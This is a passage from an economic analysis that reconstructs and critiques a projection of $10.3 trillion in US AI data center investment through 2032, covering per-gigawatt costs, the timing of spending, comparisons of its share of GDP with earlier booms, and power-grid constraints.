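Much of that increase comes from memory, though. Of the $9.1 million that Bernstein expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost, the 72 GPUs account for about $4 million and memory and storage for about $3.2 million. The analysts assume the price of the fast memory attached to the GPUs will rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. At historical prices, Bernstein reports, memory and storage would cost about $2 million per rack. A rack would then cost $7.9 million and a gigawatt about $43 billion, only 6 percent above Blackwell, or 3 percent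 a year (a reconstruction from Bernstein's figures).

The paper's 4 percent escalator falls between the two results. It looks sensible for this change of generation, though perhaps a little low while memory is scarce. Memory prices swing widely, and the price of the flash memory used for storage rose more than elevenfold from its low in April 2023 to May 2026. A shortage that raises the price of a gigawatt in 2027 could well be over by 2030. Nvidia also plans new products every year, so one transition is weak evidence for the five years after it.

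### Klein's objection and the reply

Klein asked why data centers do not get cheaper along with computing. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he measures data centers in megawatts, and argued that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. The two claims need separate tests, because the first concerns the price of a gigawatt and the second concerns demand for gigawatts.

The evidence supports Van Nieuwerburgh on price. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack performs 3.5 times as many operations per second as a Blackwell rack. It also draws 220 kilowatts, compared with 142 for the GB300, so a gigawatt of the new racks does roughly 2.3 times as much computing. Since that gigawatt costs 17 percent more, a dollar buys nearly twice as much computing as before. These ratios are approximate reconstructions, but they show that computing is getting much cheaper even though data centers cost more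 per gigawatt.

*Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia promises about ten times as many tokens per megawatt, at about a tenth of the cost per token. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Nvidia's multiple may be so much larger than Bernstein's because token output depends on memory, networking and software as well as raw operations.

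Limited grid connections support the price per megawatt. A developer with a 200 MW connection can't easily get a larger one, so it earns more by installing machines that produce more from the same power. It will pay extra for a better rack, and Nvidia can charge extra. In *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Andy730 quotes Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that the best way to reduce the cost of a token is to raise performance with each generation, not to cut the price of GPUs.

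Efficiency gains that get more computing from each megawatt can even raise the cost of a gigawatt. Buck described software that keeps the racks' combined power draw below a set limit, letting an operator install up to 40 percent more racks on the same power supply. The model campus could then add as many as 470 racks for about $1.9 billion. That would raise the cost of a gigawatt to about $50 billion, before any additional networking or cooling.

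The weak point in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is that it prices all 183 GW with Nvidia racks and assumes buyers will keep paying Nvidia's prices. Two competing chip suppliers, Broadcom and AMD, have spoken of roughly $15 billion to $20 billion of potential sales per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The Nvidia racks in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate cost about $23 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is loose because the suppliers may be counting only their own components, not complete racks. Still, if hyperscalers switched to cheaper chips, or the threat of switching forced Nvidia to lower its prices, the equipment cost could grow by less than 4 percent a year or even fall.

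On quantity, Klein's objection has more force. Anyone who needs a fixed amount of computing needs fewer megawatts when the chips improve:

power needed = computing used ÷ computing per megawatt

Van Nieuwerburgh accepts this but argues that use will rise in response, which he calls a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox. Economists often distinguish the two, using "rebound" for any extra use that follows from greater efficiency, even if it cancels only part of the saving. The Jevons paradox is the stronger case in which the extra use outweighs the saving, so total consumption rises. A partial rebound would not be enough to justify a large expansion in megawatts.

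If chips produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt, use could grow tenfold without any new capacity. Under the projection, the installed base would also be nearly four times its present size by 2032. Use would have to grow almost fortyfold to fill that larger base once all its machines were that efficient. With Bernstein's smaller gain of 2.3 times, use would have to grow about ninefold. Both figures are reconstructions that allow for only one improvement in chips, and developers will install several more generations before 2032.

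Growth on that scale is possible. Buck argued that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by prompting themselves, remove the pauses in which a person reads and types, and said that this had raised computing demand a hundredfold in one benchmark. Van Nieuwerburgh quoted a developer who described the line of waiting uses as twelve miles long. Klein, who comes from banking, drew a parallel with online balance checks, which banks expected to save them money by replacing telephone calls. Each inquiry did become cheaper, but customers made so many more that the total cost rose.

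Rental prices are better evidence than anecdotes about future uses. If efficiency were growing faster than demand, rents on existing GPUs should fall. In the summer of 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker found that they were rising, 龙 reports in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*. A startup that had rented Blackwell GPUs for about $2 an hour each expected to pay almost $4 seven months later. Baker described the increase as 50 to 60 percent, although the two prices imply that the rent nearly doubled. Either increase means that customers wanted more computing than suppliers could provide, even with better chips on the way.

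High rents in 2026 do not guarantee high rents in 2030. They partly reflect shortages of memory and electricity, which could ease just as much new capacity opens. Baker, Buck and the unnamed developer also all have a financial stake in strong demand.

Van Nieuwerburgh's reply therefore supports the $41 billion price and the assumption that it does not fall. For the 183 GW, he shows only that demand could be sufficient. He calculates that capacity without using the price of computing or the demand for it. If efficiency outpaced demand, developers would cancel or postpone projects. His completion rate would then be wrong, but his price for each gigawatt built could still be right.

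## From gigawatts and unit costs to $10.3 trillion

Multiplying 182.8 GW of capacity by the 2025 price of $41 billion per gigawatt gives $7.5 trillion, much less than $10.3 trillion. If developers opened the same number of gigawatts every year while the price rose by 4 percent a year, the cost would be about $8.6 trillion. Both amounts are reconstructions. The other $1.7 trillion arises because developers do more of the work in later, more expensive years, and because some of that work goes into data centers that open after 2032.

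### When developers spend the money

Van Nieuwerburgh counts work in the year a developer does it, so the $10.3 trillion includes what he calls "investment in projects completed later". It should also exclude 2024 work on a campus that opened in 2025.

The result depends on when developers spend the money. They have good reason to buy the IT equipment last, because chips lose value quickly and earn nothing until the building has power. The reconstruction below assumes that a developer pays for the building and power infrastructure over the two years before the opening year, half in each year, and buys all the IT equipment in the opening year. Each payment rises with the 4 percent escalator.

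A 200 MW campus that opens in 2030 would cost $9.8 billion, compared with $8.2 billion at 2025 prices. The developer would spend about $1.5 billion in 2028, another $1.5 billion in 2029 and $6.8 billion in 2030. For a campus of the same size that opens in 2034, only the first payment, about $1.7 billion in 2032, would count toward the projection.

The table applies this schedule to the two construction paths reconstructed earlier. On the steady-growth path, developers open half of the later 117.2 GW in 2033 and half in 2034, which roughly continues the 27 percent annual growth. On the early-jump path, they keep opening 27.7 GW a year after 2032. "Work done" includes partial progress, so spending a third of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus counts as a third of a gigawatt. None of these figures comes from the paper.

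| Year | Work done, steady growth (GW) | Spending, steady growth ($ trillion) | Spending, early jump ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.7 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 2026 | 12.3 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 2027 | 15.7 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 2028 | 20.0 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| 2029 | 25.4 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 2030 | 32.3 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 2031 | 41.1 | 2.13 | 1.44 |
| 2032 | 49.9 | 2.69 | 1.49 |
| Total (rounded) | 206 | 10.2 | 9.2 |

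The steady-growth path comes within about 1 percent of $10.3 trillion, so the published inputs are enough to produce the published total. Van Nieuwerburgh may have used a different path, since other combinations of openings and payment dates would give the same sum. The early-jump path uses the same capacity, starting price and escalator, but its total is about $1 trillion lower.

On the steady-growth path, developers would do nearly half of their spending in 2031 and 2032. By September 2026, when the paper appeared, they would have spent only about $0.75 trillion, some of it on data centers that are already running. 虎嗅网 puts the planned projects at about 509 GW, roughly 18 GW less than the pipeline implied by the three published outcomes. The difference is probably capacity that has opened since January 2025.

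A Goldman Sachs forecast gives some support to the slow start. According to 虎嗅网, the bank expects American AI-related investment to rise from 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. If GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 percent a year, those shares come to roughly $0.58 trillion, $0.84 trillion and $0.99 trillion. The first amount lies between the two paths, and the other two are closer to steady growth. However, Goldman may define AI-related investment differently, and its forecast ends before the steady-growth path becomes steep.

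### How much goes to projects that finish after 2032

Developers would spend about $1.5 trillion on the later projects by the end of 2032 if openings grew steadily, and about $0.7 trillion if openings jumped early and then leveled off. Steady growth leads to more spending because developers would have more work under way, with 59 GW due to open in each of the following two years rather than 28 GW.

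Spending on the later projects can also be estimated from the paper's revenue calculation, in which Van Nieuwerburgh valued the 182.7 GW in service by 2032 at about $9.61 trillion, according to 虎嗅网. Subtracting that from $10.3 trillion leaves about $0.7 trillion. But the $9.61 trillion presumably includes work done before 2025, which the investment total should leave out. Adding back about $0.2 trillion for that work gives roughly $0.9 trillion for the later projects, or around 13 percent of their eventual cost.

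However, Van Nieuwerburgh can't have reached $9.61 trillion just by pricing each gigawatt in the year it opens. That figure averages $52.6 billion per gigawatt, while the escalator gives a price of $51.9 billion in 2031 and $54.0 billion in 2032. Goldman Sachs found that developers opened 8.5 GW in 2025. Even if they then opened nothing until 2031, they would have to open more than 100 GW in 2032 alone to bring the average up to $52.6 billion, and they have already opened data centers in 2026.

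He may have included interest during construction. On the steady-growth path, the completed capacity would cost about $9.05 trillion at opening-year prices, and adding 6 percent would bring that to the reported value. That 6 percent is about a year of interest on the full cost at the 6.58 percent yield on Hyperion's debt. Or he may have valued everything at close to 2032 prices, which would give $9.86 trillion at most.

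The October version doesn't have this problem. EconoTimes reports that version's revenue requirement as $3.55 trillion, with the same 10 percent return, 50 percent cash-flow margin and six-year equipment life as in September. Those figures imply that the 188 GW in service would be worth about $9.16 trillion, or $48.7 billion per gigawatt. That falls between the averages for the two reconstructed paths, $48.4 billion and $49.4 billion, as it should with a 4 percent escalator.

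Van Nieuwerburgh therefore seems to have changed how he values completed capacity between September and October. The September value is 6 to 9 percent higher than the escalator alone would produce. If the $10.3 trillion contains the same excess, it is $0.6 trillion to $0.8 trillion higher than its stated assumptions justify, and its close match with the steady-growth path is partly coincidence.

### Why $10.3 trillion cannot be divided by 183 gigawatts

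Dividing $10.3 trillion by 182.8 GW gives $56.3 billion per gigawatt. This is 37 percent above the 2025 price and higher than even the projected 2032 price, so it cannot be the average price of the new capacity.

Dividing the investment total by 182.8 GW is wrong because the total includes work on data centers that the 182.8 GW leaves out. Dividing by all 300 GW, which counts the later projects at full size, gives about $34 billion per gigawatt. That is too low because developers will pay for most of the later 117 GW after 2032. The right divisor is the amount of work done in the period, which is 206 GW on the steady-growth path. Dividing the reconstructed $10.2 trillion by that amount gives $49.4 billion per gigawatt, a sensible average for a price that rises from $41 billion to $54 billion.

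The same mismatch affects any comparison between the investment total and a figure based on finished capacity, such as the yearly revenue requirement, because the $10.3 trillion includes capital that is not yet expected to earn anything.

### Abandoned projects

The 227 GW that developers never complete appears to add nothing to the total. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes the $10.3 trillion to the 183 GW finished by 2032 and the 118 GW finished later, and he mentions no other spending.

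In practice, developers lose money on projects they abandon. They pay for engineering studies, permits, legal work and grid connection deposits, and a few stop after construction has begun. If they spent an average of 1 percent of the full cost before abandoning a project, the 227 GW would add about $93 billion at 2025 prices, or less than 1 percent of the total. An average of 5 percent would add almost half a trillion dollars. The lower figure is more plausible for projects that never get past an announcement, which probably make up most of the abandoned capacity.

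Some of that spending would not belong in an investment total anyway. Buying land only transfers an existing asset, and a developer can often resell a site or a transformer. Some of the missing capacity may also come from campuses that open smaller than planned, since the October scenario adjusts for downsizing as well as cancellation, according to EconoTimes. Their developers may already have paid for substations sized for the original plan. Leaving out these costs makes the projection slightly too low, but construction timing has a much larger effect.

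### The total by component

If all the spending is divided in the same proportions as at the 200 MW reference campus, IT equipment accounts for about $7.0 trillion of the $10.3 trillion. The figures in both columns are reconstructions.

| Component | Campus shares throughout ($ trillion) | Machines bought in the opening year ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Data center buildings | 2.8 | 3.4 |
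| Added power infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.3 | 10.2 |

Van Nieuwerburgh seems to apply the cost shares of a 2025 campus, 68 percent for equipment and 32 percent for buildings and power systems, to all the capacity developers open over the eight years to 2032. His revenue calculation requires investors to recover 19.37 percent of their capital every year. To earn a 10 percent return, they need yearly payments of 23.0 percent of the cost of equipment, which lasts six years, and 11.7 percent of the cost of buildings and power systems, which last twenty. Weighting those two rates by the 2025 shares gives 19.37 percent.

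Constant shares are less suitable for the whole $10.3 trillion, which includes early spending on projects that open after 2032. That spending should go mostly to buildings and power. By the end of 2032, a developer with a campus due in 2034 will have bought land and perhaps put up a shell, but will have little reason to own the chips yet. The second column uses the payment schedule above, with steady growth in openings, and the equipment share falls from 68 to 61 percent.

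Equipment is by far the largest item in both columns, but the second column has about $0.7 trillion more for buildings and power infrastructure. Outside lenders mostly finance these, as Van Nieuwerburgh noted in March. The timing of purchases could therefore shift several hundred billion dollars from the hyperscalers' own funds to borrowed money without changing the total.

### From $8.2 trillion in March to $10.3 trillion in September

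The next table reconstructs the steps from the March total (200 GW at $41 billion per GW) to the September total, again assuming steady growth in openings.

| Step | Change ($ trillion) | Running total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | | 8.2 |
| Reduce capacity from 200 GW to 182.8 GW | −0.7 | 7.5 |
| Raise the price by 4 percent a year, with even openings | +1.1 | 8.6 |
| Shift openings toward later years | +0.4 | 9.0 |
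| Add early work on projects that open after 2032 | +1.5 | 10.5 |
| Remove work done before 2025, and price other early work in the year it is done | −0.3 | 10.2 |

The remaining $0.1 trillion could come from a slightly different path or payment schedule, or from whatever raised the September value of completed capacity.

The early work on later projects is the largest single step, but the escalator has a larger effect than the table shows because it also raises the price of that work. Without any escalator, the 206 GW of work would cost about $8.5 trillion, so Van Nieuwerburgh's September estimate includes only slightly more construction than his March estimate. The additional work accounts for about $0.3 trillion of the reconstructed increase, and higher prices for the other $1.7 trillion.

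Much of that $1.7 trillion is ordinary inflation, because Van Nieuwerburgh priced the March total entirely at 2025 costs. In real terms, the gap between the March total of $8.2 trillion and the September total of $10.3 trillion is therefore smaller than $2.1 trillion.

In October, Van Nieuwerburgh reversed much of the September increase. The reconstructed value of the capacity in service by 2032 fell by about $0.45 trillion, a third of the drop in total investment. The rest of the drop, about $0.9 trillion, roughly equals what the September paper seems to include for early work on later projects. He must have either removed most of that spending or assumed that developers would start it much later.

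## The share of GDP and the comparison with earlier booms

The projected spending averages $1.29 trillion a year, or 3.63 percent of GDP, which implies an average GDP of about $35.5 trillion over the eight years. Both dollar amounts are nominal.

U.S. GDP was about $30.8 trillion in 2025. If it grows by 4 percent a year, it reaches $40.5 trillion in 2032 and averages $35.5 trillion over the period. Van Nieuwerburgh therefore probably used nominal growth of 4 percent for his baseline, although this rate is inferred.

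The October version also points to 4 percent growth. Its figures of nearly $9 trillion and 3.2 percent of GDP agree at that rate, while at 5 percent the share would round to 3.1 percent. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reported that the $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue the data centers would need is roughly 9 percent of GDP, which implies GDP of about $41 trillion around 2032. This comparison is a looser check, because 5 percent growth would also give a share that rounds to 9 percent.

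Van Nieuwerburgh assumed nominal GDP growth of 5 percent in the March draft, so he seems to have lowered the rate by September. At 5 percent growth, the increase in projected spending from $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion raises its share of GDP from 2.8 to 3.5 percent. Slower GDP growth adds only the last 0.13 points.

### What faster growth would do to the share

许 reports that in the podcast Van Nieuwerburgh recalculated the share of GDP under two more optimistic assumptions. With 3 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth, for nominal growth of 5 percent, he put it at about 3.5 percent. If AI raised productivity enough to bring real growth to 4 percent, the share would still be about 3 percent. He concluded that a one-point change in the macroeconomic assumptions makes little difference.

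The table checks this by holding investment at $10.3 trillion and changing only the growth of GDP from its 2025 level.

| Nominal GDP growth per year | Average GDP, 2025–2032 | Investment as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $34.2 trillion | 3.76% |
| 4% | $35.5 trillion | 3.63% |
| 5% | $36.8 trillion | 3.50% |
| 6% | $38.1 trillion | 3.38% |
| 7% | $39.5 trillion | 3.26% |

His first test is right. His second slightly understates the share, since 4 percent real growth and 3 percent inflation make 7 percent nominal growth, which puts the share nearer 3.3 percent than 3. A 3.0 percent share would require nominal growth of more than 9 percent a year. He was probably rounding in conversation. The difference doesn't change his conclusion, because each extra percentage point of annual growth lowers the share by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

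Extra GDP growth clearly makes the buildout easier to afford only if it is real growth. Higher inflation would also raise nominal GDP, but it would probably push up the price of a gigawatt faster than the 4 percent a year that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, so spending as a share of GDP would hardly change.

In the central case, GDP and the cost of a gigawatt apparently both grow by 4 percent a year. If so, a gigawatt costs about 0.13 percent of that year's GDP no matter which year it is built. Spending as a share of GDP then depends only on how much capacity developers build each year.

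### The share in each year

The next table divides the spending on the two construction paths reconstructed earlier by GDP growing at 4 percent.

| Year | Steady growth | Early jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 2026 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 2027 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 2028 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 2029 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 2030 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 2031 | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| 2032 | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Whole period | 3.6% | 3.2% |

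On the steady-growth path, which comes closest to the published total, spending stays below 3.63 percent of GDP until 2030 and then climbs to 6.6 percent by 2032. Even if the economy could manage 3.6 percent every year, it might not manage 6.6 percent in one year, because builders would need far more electricians, transformers and credit at once. On the early-jump path, the strain would begin in 2027 and then stay level.

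### The earlier booms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the projection with five earlier American investment booms and finds it larger than any of them relative to the economy. His figures for the earlier booms differed between March and September.

| Boom | September share | September period | March share | March period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI buildout | 3.63% | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 2025–2032 |
| Railroads | 2.24% | 1870–1890 | 2.4% | 1865–1890 |
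| Highways | 1.13% | 1950s | 1.6% | 1956–1973 |
| Telecom and fiber | 1.10% | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1996–2003 |
| Canals | about 0.66% | – | – | – |
| Electrification | about 0.5% | – | 1.1% | 1905–1925 |

The September shares for railroads and telecom come from EconoTimes, and those for canals and electrification come from 许's account of the podcast. The highway figure comes from 吳 (2026), *美國AI基建投資破紀錄 規模超越19世紀鐵路建設*, a Taiwanese report based on South Korea's *Chosun Daily*.

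AI ranks first and railroads second in both versions, but the order below them changes. Electrification's share falls by more than half, and it drops from third among the earlier booms to last. Highways and telecom, which were far apart in March, are nearly tied in September.

The new dates cannot explain all of these differences. The telecom share rose by more than a third although the period stayed the same, so Van Nieuwerburgh must have changed the data or the definition of telecom investment. For railroads, he dropped the years 1865 to 1869. If that were the only change, investment in those five years would have had to average about 3.1 percent of GDP (our calculation) for the overall figure to fall from 2.4 to 2.24 percent. That is unlikely, because railroad companies laid much less track per year in the late 1860s than in the early 1870s or the 1880s. The highway figure may cover a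 different period. Congress authorized the interstate program in 1956, and crews built most of it after 1960, so an average for the 1950s would leave out the busiest years. But he may have meant "the 1950s" loosely.

Revisions this large within six months show how uncertain the historical estimates are. Official U.S. figures for annual GDP begin in 1929, so the GDP figures for the canal, railroad and early electrification booms are economists' reconstructions. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the podcast that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis, and said he aimed to show the scale of the boom, not to claim false precision.

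AI's lead over railroads would survive errors of this size. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the AI buildout is 50 percent larger than the railroad boom. The September figures make it 62 percent larger and the October share of 3.2 percent of GDP makes it 43 percent larger, so his round number is compatible with both. At the September GDP baseline, AI investment would have to fall to about $6.4 trillion for its average share to match the railroads' 2.24 percent, or to about $6.8 trillion if the older figure of 2.4 percent is right.

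### Track, trains and chips

A more serious difficulty is that the figures don't include the same things. The railroad data omit locomotives and rolling stock, the cars that ran on the track, and Van Nieuwerburgh said this may slightly understate the railroad boom. That equipment would have had to cost 62 percent as much as everything else the railroads built to close the gap with AI, so including it would probably leave AI in first place.

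But the same rule can be applied to AI. A data center's building and grid connection resemble a railroad's track and stations, because they are the fixed structure in which shorter-lived machines work. The IT equipment, about two-thirds of the AI total, is the closest counterpart to the locomotives. Without it, AI investment would average about 1.2 percent of GDP, or 1.4 percent if developers buy their machines only in the year a campus opens. Both figures are reconstructions. On this basis, the AI buildout would be a little larger than the highway and telecom booms and much smaller than the railroad boom. The highway figure presumably excludes cars and trucks as well.

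Whether to include the chips depends on the question. They belong in an estimate of how much money investors must find, which is Van Nieuwerburgh's question, but not in a comparison of how much permanent infrastructure each boom left behind. The claim that AI exceeds the railroads is based on structures and machines for AI but only structures for the railroads. Adding rolling stock to the railroad figure would make the comparison more reliable.

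### Eight years against twenty-one

The railroad average also covers a longer period, 21 years that include the depression of the 1870s, while the AI average covers eight years of planned expansion. Averages over short, busy periods tend to be higher. Van Nieuwerburgh noted that railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years, so the average for that boom's best eight years may be much closer to 3.63 percent than the 21-year average is.

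In an article on the March draft, Columbia Business School described an AI buildout of 2.8 percent of GDP as "larger than the railroad boom at its peak". That is true only if the peak means the whole multi-decade period. In its strongest years, the railroad boom was larger than the AI average in either version of the paper.

EconoTimes makes a related point, that the percentages compare yearly investment with output and do not measure the total invested in each boom. Multiplying each share by the number of years gives a rough cumulative measure:

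| Boom | Average share × years | Cumulative investment, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.24% × 21 | 0.47 |
| AI buildout | 3.63% × 8 | 0.29 |
| Highways (March figures) | 1.6% × 18 | 0.29 |
| Telecom and fiber | 1.10% × 8 | 0.09 |

By this reconstructed measure, Americans put nearly half a year's GDP into railroads over two decades and would put a bit more than a quarter of a year's GDP into AI infrastructure by 2032. To match the railroads over 21 years, AI investment would have to average about 1.4 percent of GDP from 2033 through 2045. That is quite possible, since some projects in the pipeline finish after 2032, but the projection doesn't cover those years.

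Telecom is the best match for length. Both periods last eight years, and the AI share is 3.3 times as large.

### A projection against recorded spending

The railroad, highway and telecom figures are estimates of past spending, so they already reflect canceled lines and failed companies. Most of the AI figure still depends on Van Nieuwerburgh's completion rates.

News coverage has blurred this distinction. In *The AI Economy*, a Talking Points Memo post, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, cited the Brookings numbers and wrote that AI "is already" the biggest infrastructure build in American history from one year to the next. Those numbers do not support "already". AI investment in 2026 is 1.7 to 2.0 percent of GDP on the reconstructed paths and 1.8 percent in the Goldman Sachs forecast. All three figures are below the railroad average and less than half the share railroads reached in their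 best years. On Goldman's forecast, AI investment passes the railroad average in 2027.

The five hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure for 2026, more than $800 billion, equals about 2.5 percent of American GDP, which does exceed the railroad average. But this measure is too broad for the comparison because not all of that money goes into American data centers.

### Why GDP would rise by less than the spending

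Investment equal to 3.63 percent of GDP would not make GDP 3.63 percent larger. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $4 million rack from a factory abroad, investment rises by up to $4 million and imports rise by the same amount. The two entries cancel, so GDP does not change.

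Much of an AI data center's equipment comes from abroad. If all of it were imported, and the buildings and power infrastructure were entirely American, the domestic part of the projected spending would be about 1.2 percent of GDP. If half the value of the equipment were domestic, the domestic part would be about 2.4 percent. Both figures are reconstructions from the cost shares of the 200 MW campus. The actual share is probably between the two, because some electrical machinery for the buildings is also imported, while some of the price of an Nvidia rack pays for chip design done in the United States. How much of that design work counts toward American GDP depends partly on the price declared at import.

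The investment manager PIMCO estimated that AI-related activity added about half a percentage point to GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The firm said it would have added more if companies had not imported the servers and related components. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft made a much stronger claim, that AI infrastructure investment accounted for "essentially all" of GDP growth in the fourth quarter of that year. He gave no source for the claim and did not mention imports. If he compared total AI investment with GDP growth without subtracting imports, the claim overstates AI's contribution.

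GDP growth also depends on how much investment rises from year to year. A country that invests $1.3 trillion in data centers every year gets no further growth from that spending after the first year. On the early-jump path, AI investment would add about 1.7 percentage points to nominal growth in 2027, before subtracting imports, but only about 0.3 points in 2028 and less after that. On the steady-growth path, the contribution would increase every year until 2032, and GDP growth would fall sharply if investment then leveled off.

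The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official statistics, as currently compiled, probably miss part of the investment by the five hyperscalers. If the accounts included all of it, GDP would be about 0.4 percent higher than reported and about 0.6 percent higher than without an AI boom, which implies that the accounts captured only about a third of the effect. The shortfall can arise when customs officials record a server's arrival but the investment data miss its purchase, because the import is then subtracted from GDP with no matching investment added.

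No official series covers AI investment, so even the recorded figures are estimates. Epoch AI sums computer spending above its earlier trend, data center construction spending, and its own estimate for networking equipment. The total includes imported machines, so it is comparable to Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63 percent but not to the net contributions that PIMCO reports.

Imports reduce the buildout's contribution to GDP, and so does any other domestic investment it displaces. The buildout competes with other projects for materials and for workers such as electricians. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the boom is raising the price of labor, electricity and commercial real estate, and reducing the construction of houses and apartments. Brown describes the same competition in credit markets, where data center developers borrow alongside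 home buyers and a federal government with a deficit of about $2 trillion a year.

On the other hand, the $10.3 trillion leaves out consumption that AI encourages by raising stock prices. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, says AI raises demand through this wealth effect as well as through capital spending, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. The added consumption would disappear quickly if stock prices fell.

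### How long the assets last

GDP counts investment before subtracting wear and obsolescence, so a dollar spent on a chip counts the same in these comparisons as a dollar spent on a railroad embankment. But Van Nieuwerburgh assumes in his revenue calculation that IT equipment lasts only six years, while well-maintained track and roadbeds can last for many decades. In the March draft, he also warned that AI hardware has a shorter economic life than aircraft and other traditional collateral, because new chips and changes in model design can make it obsolete while it still works.

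On the steady-growth path, companies would buy about $6.2 trillion of IT equipment from 2025 through 2032. If each machine lost value evenly over six years, the equipment would have lost about $2.6 trillion of its value by the end of 2032, even though companies would have bought nearly half of it in the last two years. This reconstruction uses accounting lives, and a chip can still earn money after its owner has written it off.

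Many of the telecom companies that laid fiber in the late 1990s went bankrupt, but later owners used the fiber for decades. If AI demand disappointed, others could similarly reuse the buildings, substations and grid connections. The chips, however, which account for most of the spending, could be reused for only a few years. Keeping the data centers at the technical frontier would require replacing the chips, and the projection does not appear to include that spending.

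## The case that less will be spent

Greenstein thinks firms may well build only half of what Van Nieuwerburgh projects. His first objection is that spending 3 percent of GDP on data centers would take "a massive redirection of material and labor", and he thinks a share close to that is unlikely.

He was writing about the October version, so half of the projected spending would be 1.6 percent of GDP a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will be slightly higher, at 1.8 percent. Spending could therefore be half of what was projected without any crash, if developers simply stopped raising it faster than the economy grows.

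### Electricity

Running continuously, the new data centers would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, a terawatt-hour being a billion kilowatt-hours:

183 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1,600 TWh

American homes together use roughly 183 GW. The country's nuclear plants have a total capacity of 98 GW, a little over half as much, according to *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, a July 2026 column in Inside Climate News. Its writer calls forecasts much smaller than 183 GW "insane".

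Data centers don't draw their full capacity all year. The American Public Power Association reports that Goldman Sachs' analysts assume an average of 70 percent, which would lower yearly use to about 1,120 TWh. This would reduce the need for fuel more than the need for construction, because a utility still needs enough plants and wires to meet peak demand.

Adding the data centers that already existed at the start of 2025 brings the reconstructed total for the end of 2032 to about 221 GW, or 1,350 TWh a year at the same 70 percent utilization. Utilities forecast almost exactly that amount for 2035, according to a March 2026 survey described by S&P Global, a financial and energy data company. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario therefore reaches that level three years earlier than the utilities expect, and skeptics already suspect the utilities' forecasts of counting some projects twice.

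BNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in one year. To meet the projection, developers would have to add about 174 GW in the seven years after 2025, when 8.5 GW opened. The grid would supply 70 GW of that at its record pace, and the other 104 GW would need its own power plants.

Developers have announced 124 GW of gas plants at data center sites, but BloombergNEF could match only 56 percent of that capacity, about 69 GW, to a target opening date. Together with the grid connections, those 69 GW would support at most 139 GW of new data centers by the end of 2032. This estimate is likely too high for two reasons. First, a site that runs on its own plants needs spare generators for breakdowns, so a gigawatt of gas capacity supports less than a gigawatt of data center. Second, many of the plants are meant to be temporary, according to the firm's November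 report, *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Their owners plan to move to the grid when they can, which will take up connections that other projects need.

The grid is short of power stations. Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs said in January that almost all American grids will lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Grids normally aim for a reserve of at least 15 percent. Utility Dive reports that Bank of America's analysts think the country could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years and expect regulated utilities to add only about 93 GW. Independent power companies and data center developers will build some of the rest, so the shortage is likely to be smaller than the 137 GW difference.

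### Queues, equipment and workers

A developer that wants grid power waits in a queue that also holds speculative requests. BloombergNEF found that when Ohio Power, a utility, made large customers commit money in advance, its queue fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, a drop of at least 57 percent. Some of the remaining projects will fail too. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that developers will abandon 43 percent of his pipeline. The Ohio queue probably contained more speculative requests than a vetted list of projects would, but the comparison suggests that his assumed rate isn't excessive.

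The time it takes to plan and build a data center is a more direct reason to doubt the 2032 date. BNEF finds that hyperscalers take 5.3 years from the start of planning to completion, while other developers take 8.4 years. At that pace, a hyperscaler would have to start by about September 2027 to open by the end of 2032, and any other developer would have had to start by August 2024. Most of the capacity recently added to BNEF's list belongs to these other developers.

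Nearly all of the difference is in the time before construction starts, which is 3 years for the hyperscalers and 5.7 for the others. An experienced developer could close part of the gap by taking over a slow project, and BNEF says development times are shortening. But they would have to shorten a great deal for projects announced in 2026 to contribute much by 2032.

Those projects are also large for the companies that propose them. BNEF compared each of the 100 largest with the biggest project its developer had previously delivered. The median ratio rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 at the end of 2025.

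An on-site gas plant avoids the queue for a grid connection but requires a turbine. Buyers ordered 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, by S&P Global's count. For some years before 2024, yearly orders ranged from almost nothing to 11 GW, and the highest total in recent decades was 66 GW in 2000. At the pace of early 2026, this year's orders would exceed the 2000 total. Manufacturers have to expand before they can deliver that many turbines, and data centers must share them with utilities that need new plants for other customers. A data center with its own plant also still needs large transformers, which were already scarce before 2026.

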